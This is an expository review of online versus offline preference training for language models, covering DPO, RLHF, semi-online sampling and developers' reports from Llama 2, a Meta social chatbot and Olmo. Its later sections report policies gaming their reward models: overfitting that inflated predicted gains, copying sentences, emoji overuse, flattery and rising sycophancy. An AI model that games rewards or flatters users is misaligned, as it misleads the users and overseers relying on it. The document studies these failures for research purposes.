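Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, attribute the gap to coverage, meaning how well the SFT model's answers represent those a trained policy might write. Let C be the largest ratio of an answer's probability under a policy to its probability under the SFT model, and let ε be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the SFT model's answers. They prove that the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times C√ε. For DPO, C is the largest ratio over all possible policies, whereas for RLHF it only has to cover policies within a certain KL divergence of the SFT model, so it can be much smaller.

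The difference comes from the KL penalty, which RLHF computes on new answers from the policy. If the reward model's scores all lie between −R and R, moving away from the SFT model can raise the average score by at most 2R. A policy with a KL penalty above 2R would have a worse total than the SFT model, so the divergence cannot exceed 2R/β, where β is the penalty's weight. DPO has no such limit, because its implicit reward can take any value on answers outside the data. If the SFT model gives some answers zero probability, a policy can fit the labels well and still have infinite KL divergence from the SFT model.

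This proof assumes bounded scores, which developers can enforce by clipping. It also needs answers with zero probability to show that DPO fails outright, and real language models have none. In practice, C is finite but enormous for DPO, so the theory neither gives a useful guarantee nor predicts failure. Song and colleagues acknowledge that C can also be very large for RLHF, even when the KL divergence is limited.

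Their practical test is more persuasive. They kept DPO's fixed pairs but added a KL penalty computed on fresh answers from the policy, which no person or reward model had judged. On summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, this raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. The win rate was still lower than PPO's in earlier work, so controlling the drift probably explains only part of the gap between DPO and PPO.

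The shuffled-data experiment mainly rules out a simpler version of the coverage explanation, in which a wider range of training answers is enough. A policy trained on shuffled data still receives no correction on the answers it currently writes, which is the fault that Song and colleagues identify. The comparison at equal KL divergence is harder to reconcile with their explanation. If offline policies merely drifted too far, the gap between online and offline training should disappear when both policies have drifted the same distance. The gap remains, so offline training must also move the policy in worse directions.

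Three of the same researchers later argued that coverage was only part of the explanation. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) start from the puzzle that a reward model trained on the original pairs can label any number of new answers, but those labels contain no new information about what people want. They prove that online and offline training end at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of scoring rules and training finds the exact optimum of each loss. This holds however many pairs there are and whatever answers they cover.

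Online and offline DPO did not produce the same policy in these experiments. On summarisation, online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 points in win rate, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the training data. Both versions used the same loss, kind of regularisation and settings, which also suggests that weak regularisation is not the only cause of the gap.

Their explanation is that judging an answer is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for judging summaries from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to find a policy that scores well under that rule. In offline training, the policy has to learn the harder skill, writing, directly from the same preference pairs. This explanation assumes that the rule for judging is simpler than the procedure for writing, and that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler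 rules. In support of the first assumption, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as full-sized ones.

Swamy and colleagues then looked for tasks where they expected the advantage of online training to disappear. When the summaries were only two words long, writing one was barely harder than judging one, and online training added about one point. Online training added nothing when quality was measured by word overlap with a particular human summary, because a judge needed to know that summary and anyone who knew it could copy it.

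Both results fit the explanation, but other explanations predict them too. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better, and Song and colleagues would also expect a smaller gap between online and offline training. In the word-overlap test, the reward model had to learn a standard that it could hardly infer from the text, and under any explanation, an inaccurate reward model gives online training little useful signal.

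In another experiment, which bears more directly on distribution shift, Swamy and colleagues built a dataset in which the SFT model had written every answer. Online DPO starting from the SFT model then only matched offline DPO, but a round of online DPO on answers from the offline-trained policy still improved that policy. They use this result to argue that the advantage of reward models does not come from more varied training data. It also fits the view that old pairs work well until the policy has moved, and that new samples begin to help after that.

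The two explanations are compatible. Fresh samples show how the policy currently behaves, and they are more useful if the reward model scores unfamiliar answers more accurately than the policy's implicit reward does. Swamy and colleagues found that the reward model did better when they used both kinds of reward to choose among new summaries from the SFT model and from a DPO policy.

### How fresh the samples must be

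In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model that generates the training answers was updated to match the policy. In offline DPO, the starting model generated all the answers. In online DPO, the generating model was updated at every training step, and in "semi-online" versions it was updated every 5, 10 or 100 steps. They also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

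All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a fixed 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers to open-ended prompts. The mathematics columns below show accuracy. GPT-4o judged the answers for AlpacaEval 2 and for Arena-Hard, another chatbot benchmark.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
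| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, update every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, update every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, update every 5 steps | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, training on responses from a copy of the policy up to 100 steps old worked as well as training on responses from the current policy. On open-ended tasks, training was too unstable when the copy was updated every 100 steps, and updating it every 10 steps scored seven points lower on Arena-Hard than online DPO. That difference was less than one point with an older GPT-4 judge, so it may reflect the judge more than the training. The general pattern is that samples have to be recent but don't have to come from the current policy, which agrees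 with the experiments by Tang and colleagues, where light shuffling did no harm.

In the mathematics experiments, a program checked answers by the same standard in every run, and the offline pairs came from the policy's own starting checkpoint. Offline DPO still scored about five points lower than online training on MATH-500, so some of the harm from old data is not caused by an outdated reward model.

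On open-ended tasks, the fixed reward model favoured longer answers, and answers grew longer during online training. To account for this, Lanchantin and colleagues chose the final model with a length-adjusted score, but they did not retrain the reward model. On mathematics, the policy's choice of next token became much less varied in all the online and semi-online runs, and adding a term to reward variety did not reliably prevent this. They could not tell whether offline DPO had the same effect, because they measured variety in the training answers, which the offline policy had not written. Training on fresh samples may thus speed up the loss of variety, and this loss makes a reward model's errors hard to correct.

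### The case for offline data

A policy can learn online only from answers it can write. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that outside data can demonstrate behaviour that a model does not yet produce reliably. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the quality of such data had large effects. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs from UltraFeedback and used a large reward model to grade the answers. When they kept the worst answer as the loser and improved the winner from low quality to the best available, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 25.8 to 36.5. When they kept the best answer as the winner and changed the loser, the score varied only between 33.6 and 36.5.

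This is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Tang and colleagues, in which high-quality pairs failed. Tang and colleagues took both answers in each pair from the same strong policy, whereas Pan and colleagues took answers from several models and trained a policy about ten times as large. No experiment shows which of these differences matters.

Pan and colleagues also tried a version of online DPO in which the winners stayed fixed and the current policy wrote only the losers. It scored 37.6, barely above the 35.8 from imitating the winners, and they prove that the two methods are nearly equivalent when β is small. But a good new answer from the policy can never win in this version, and such wins are how the online methods in the other studies can improve on their data. When the policy's own output made up 10% of the mix, the score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good winners, but only from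 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain.

The other argument for offline training is that it is cheaper and faster, particularly for agents that act over many steps. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to research questions on the web. In a trial of online training with GRPO, 50 training steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They trained their final agent offline instead, first on 33,000 worked examples and then with DPO on about 21,000 pairs. It answered 26.6% of the questions in BrowseComp-ZH, a difficult Chinese search benchmark, compared with 25.5% for WebSailor-32B, an online-trained system four times its size.

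WebExplorer, another agent with 8 billion parameters, used online reinforcement learning and scored 31.8%. These systems learned from different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. Scores for the same system before and after reinforcement learning are more informative, but the results are mixed. Zhou and colleagues list a rise from 28.3% to 44.1% for WebSailor-v2 and a slight fall from 15.7% to 15.1% for DeepDive. Their own DPO stage added only 2.4 points, so most of their agent's ability came from imitating worked examples.

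The agent had written its DPO pairs just before the DPO stage began, so they were also less stale than "offline" suggests. For developers who can afford to sample again, semi-online training removes some of the delay because all the answers for the next 10 or 100 steps can be generated in parallel, though an agent's search fees would stay the same.

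## What developers report from deployed systems

Developers had been collecting labels on their policies' latest answers for several years by the time Casper and colleagues listed the problem in 2023. Real people judged the answers in the developers' reports, unlike in the simulated experiments. But a company improving a product usually changes several things at once, so it is harder to tell how much the new labels contributed.

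### From continuous labelling to weekly batches

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. To keep up with the shift, they had labellers judge the current policy's answers throughout training, and they retrained the reward model 19 times on all the labels collected so far. They also trained offline versions with the same number of labels, all on answers from the original model.

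On Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, people liked the online and offline versions about equally. In summarisation, with 60,000 labels for each version, they preferred the online one 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. Repeating the runs with human labels was expensive, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that the online version's gain on an automatic measure of summary quality may be largely noise.

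The online version also learnt to copy whole sentences, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Yet labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. They had been instructed to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some may have looked for copied sentences to check accuracy quickly. More labels from the same people would probably have reinforced the copying.

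Ziegler and colleagues say they failed to notice this in time partly because they collected labels continuously. By the time they identified a poor labeller, the reward model had already trained on some of that person's labels. The software was also complicated. A bug in labelling, reward model training or reinforcement learning would break the whole run, and it was hard to work on one part at a time. They recommend labelling in batches instead and freezing the reward model while the policy trains.

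*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its reward model and policy roughly once a week. Crowdworkers chatted with the latest policies and chose between two answers at each turn. The researchers added these comparisons to the old ones, then trained a new reward model and a new policy rather than continuing to train the previous ones. Because they expected reinforcement learning to make answers less varied, they deployed several policies at once, taken from different rounds and points in training.

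Their comparison of old and new data is the most useful part for judging the practice. One run used about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of answers from their pre-RLHF models. The other used the same number, split equally among those models, rejection sampling (writing several answers and showing the one the reward model scores highest) and RLHF policies. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The total was fixed, unlike in the pooled arm of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, so newer labels helped even when they replaced old ones.

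The comparison still doesn't isolate the reward model's effect. Each policy was trained on conversations from its own dataset, so the prompts differed as well as the scores. Rejection sampling may also account for some of the gain.

Even with weekly updates, the reward model predicted much larger improvements during training than crowdworkers found. Much of the discrepancy came from the conversations leading up to each answer. In training, the policy wrote only the final reply to a conversation written by other models, whereas with crowdworkers it helped write the whole conversation. Distribution shift can therefore come from the prompts, even if the reward model has been trained on many of the policy's answers.

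The way developers collect labels can also leave a gap in the data that more labels of the same kind would not fill. At an earlier stage of the project, many policies gave exaggerated replies to sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. For the safety data, crowdworkers had tried to provoke harmful answers and had picked the *more* harmful of each pair. The data therefore contained examples of what to avoid but little about how to handle a difficult request well. The policies' harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range in the data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on more helpfulness prompts, and proposed asking crowdworkers to pick the best answer in future.

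### Llama 2's five versions

Meta said it updated its reward model because of distribution shift. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on a new policy's answers, so Meta collected comparisons from the latest models before each new round of tuning. Annotators produced about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta trained five successive RLHF versions.

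As the models improved, annotators rated a growing share of pairs as nearly tied, and these pairs are hard to learn from. The helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 81% of pairs in which one answer was significantly better, but on only 55% of those in which the difference was negligible. Bai and colleagues similarly found that their final reward model was 74% accurate on pairs from the earliest models and 67% accurate on pairs from RLHF policies, even though it had trained on both. Some of the loss of accuracy on newer answers is therefore due to the answers being closer in quality rather than to an outdated reward model.

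The third version was worse than earlier ones at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta was then training each new version to imitate the best answers from rejection sampling, and version 3 learnt only from version 2's answers. Meta later added the best answers from all earlier versions, which it says fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, though it gives no figures. The reward model had received new labels throughout, so keeping it up to date did not prevent the regression. The fix resembles pooling labels across rounds, but it pools the answers that the policy imitates.

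Meta also checked for overoptimisation by scoring answers with a second reward model, trained on public preference datasets. Its scores did not diverge from those of the main reward models, and *Llama 2* suggests that repeated updates may have helped. This agreement is weak evidence against overoptimisation, because the main reward models were also trained on public datasets and may have shared some of the second model's errors. Meta does not report results for a version trained without the updates.

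### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

The fullest public record comes from another Meta project. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, seven from before the public launch in July 2024 and eight from after it. For each version, Meta sampled recent conversations, had annotators choose the more engaging of two answers, and trained a new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. It then trained a new policy, starting again from Llama 3.1 70B, and tested it for a week on randomly chosen users. Pooling labels and restarting the policy also worked best in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues.

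The table shows how often two of the reward models agreed with annotators on four batches of comparisons from late 2024. Guessing would score 0.5. In static comparisons, annotators judged the last answer in a finished conversation, while in interactive ones they chatted with the character themselves.

| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
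| September, static | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| December, static | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |
| September, interactive | 0.608 | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.513 |
| December, interactive | 0.644 | 0.631 | 0.648 | 0.669 |

The September model lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing on static comparisons within a month, and nearly all of it on interactive ones. The December model, which was trained on labels from all four batches, did well on each batch, with no loss of accuracy on the earlier ones. This is a strong practical case for companies to refresh the reward models they rely on.

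It does not cleanly measure how the policy's changes affected the reward model, because much else changed between batches. Users brought different conversations and characters, and Meta adjusted the sample to balance languages, topics and conversation lengths. The questions for annotators changed, and after launch the characters began to send images. Some of the answers came from older models or from prompts that experts wrote to produce alternatives.

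The September model's accuracy fell at once and then stayed about the same for three batches, which also suggests that gradual policy change is not the whole explanation. If it were, accuracy should have fallen steadily as the policy moved further away. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch contains fairly distinct preferences. None of these developers reports a direct test, in which the same annotators would judge old and new policies' answers to the same prompts.

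Disagreement between annotators makes the figures even harder to interpret. In a separate test, three annotators judged each pair. A reward model that had not trained on these pairs matched a randomly chosen annotator 59% of the time, but when all three annotators agreed, it matched their verdict 67% of the time. Training on the new pairs raised its agreement with unanimous verdicts to about 71% and barely changed its agreement with a random annotator. A reward model can therefore predict people's preferences better than a low score on a new batch suggests.

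### The failure of version 12

Meta judged each version by two measures of engagement. Breadth reflects how regularly people used the product, and depth reflects how much people used it if they used it at all. Seven of the eight versions after launch improved on their predecessors, and version 11 raised depth by 18.2%. Version 12 left breadth almost unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%.

The reward model had predicted a large improvement. On prompts from user traffic, it rated version 12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testing, it rated them higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had overfitted to the user conversations that the reward model's training data came from, and had begun producing answers that the reward model could not score reliably. The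 warning sign was the gap between results on the two sets of prompts, rather than disagreement among several reward models, as Casper and colleagues had suggested.

Meta now aims to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%, and ideally at 60%. Stopping when the predicted improvement becomes suspiciously large is one answer to the survey's question of how far to train the policy between updates. However, the threshold is based on a single clear failure. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within it and engagement rose again, but Meta had also changed its annotation guidelines and training data, so the threshold may not fully explain the increase.

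Emojis were one reason for those changes. The share of answers containing emojis rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, much as the share containing lists did in the invented example, and fell after Meta intervened. Emojis alone do not explain the failure, since version 11 used them heavily and was one of the most successful versions. But Meta did notice an overused feature and correct it while the policy could still write answers without it.

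Correcting the reward model may not be enough. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, yet the average number of emojis per answer rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. If so, a new version can pick up a habit from the old version's replies, which appear in its training prompts. The reward model may still have contributed by favouring the enthusiastic tone that often accompanies emojis.

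An A/B test gives more direct evidence that the age of the prompts matters. Meta trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier models' traffic. The newer prompts led to 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. This test used out-of-date conversations, unlike semi-online training, where the answers are slightly out of date. It supports the finding by Bai and colleagues that shift in the conversations matters, but doesn't show the value of new preference labels.

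The company targets engagement, which does not measure benefit to users. Nie and colleagues found that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups could learn to reward flattery. They decided against using such predictions directly in reinforcement learning. But the main reward model learnt which answers annotators found engaging, and flattery would count as a success in the A/B tests if it kept people talking.

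Meta omits some details that would help outsiders interpret its results. It reports engagement only as percentage changes, and the main text gives no KL divergence between versions, so it is unclear how far the policy had moved when the reward model's accuracy fell. Other companies have published less about this kind of product. Nie and colleagues describe the methods behind Character.AI and Replika, two competing services, as opaque.

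### Checkable rewards and pairs written by other models

Meta still needed a learned reward model because social chat has no set of correct answers to check replies against. For mathematics and some kinds of instruction, a program can check the answer instead. The Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data, show how much such checks can reduce the reward model's role.

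*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that GPT-4o rather than people rated the answers used for OLMo 2's DPO training. The developers then trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on preference data that included the policy's own answers. But the final stage of reinforcement learning used mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints, and the reward model was used only to initialize PPO's value network. For the 1- and 32-billion-parameter models, the developers used GRPO and needed no reward model.

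The reinforcement learning stage had therefore switched to checkable rewards, while DPO trained the model on preferences about open-ended answers. This avoids the problem of an outdated reward model, but the answers in the preference pairs may still come from a model other than the one being trained. Lambert lists the need for preference data on the model's own answers as one of the two main challenges in collecting such data, along with cost and complexity.

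Olmo 3 relied heavily on other models' answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes Olmo 3's 260,000 preference pairs. In 125,000 of them, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, on the assumption that the larger model's answer was better. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and the remaining 10,000 were multi-turn conversations.

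*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that using better models to write the answers did not at first improve on OLMo 2's data, but deliberately making the losing answers worse did. Pan and colleagues, however, found that the losing answer's quality made little difference. The two teams used different models and data, so it is unclear when a large quality gap between answers helps more than keeping the answers close to the policy's own.

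Pairs from other models can also introduce faults. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate of sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) more than doubled during DPO and remained high after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Training only on the Qwen pairs produced more sycophancy than training only on the GPT-judged pairs. A program that checks mathematics doesn't measure whether a model is too agreeable in conversation, so the last stage had little chance of correcting the fault. To find it, a person or another model has to judge the trained policy's own open-ended answers.
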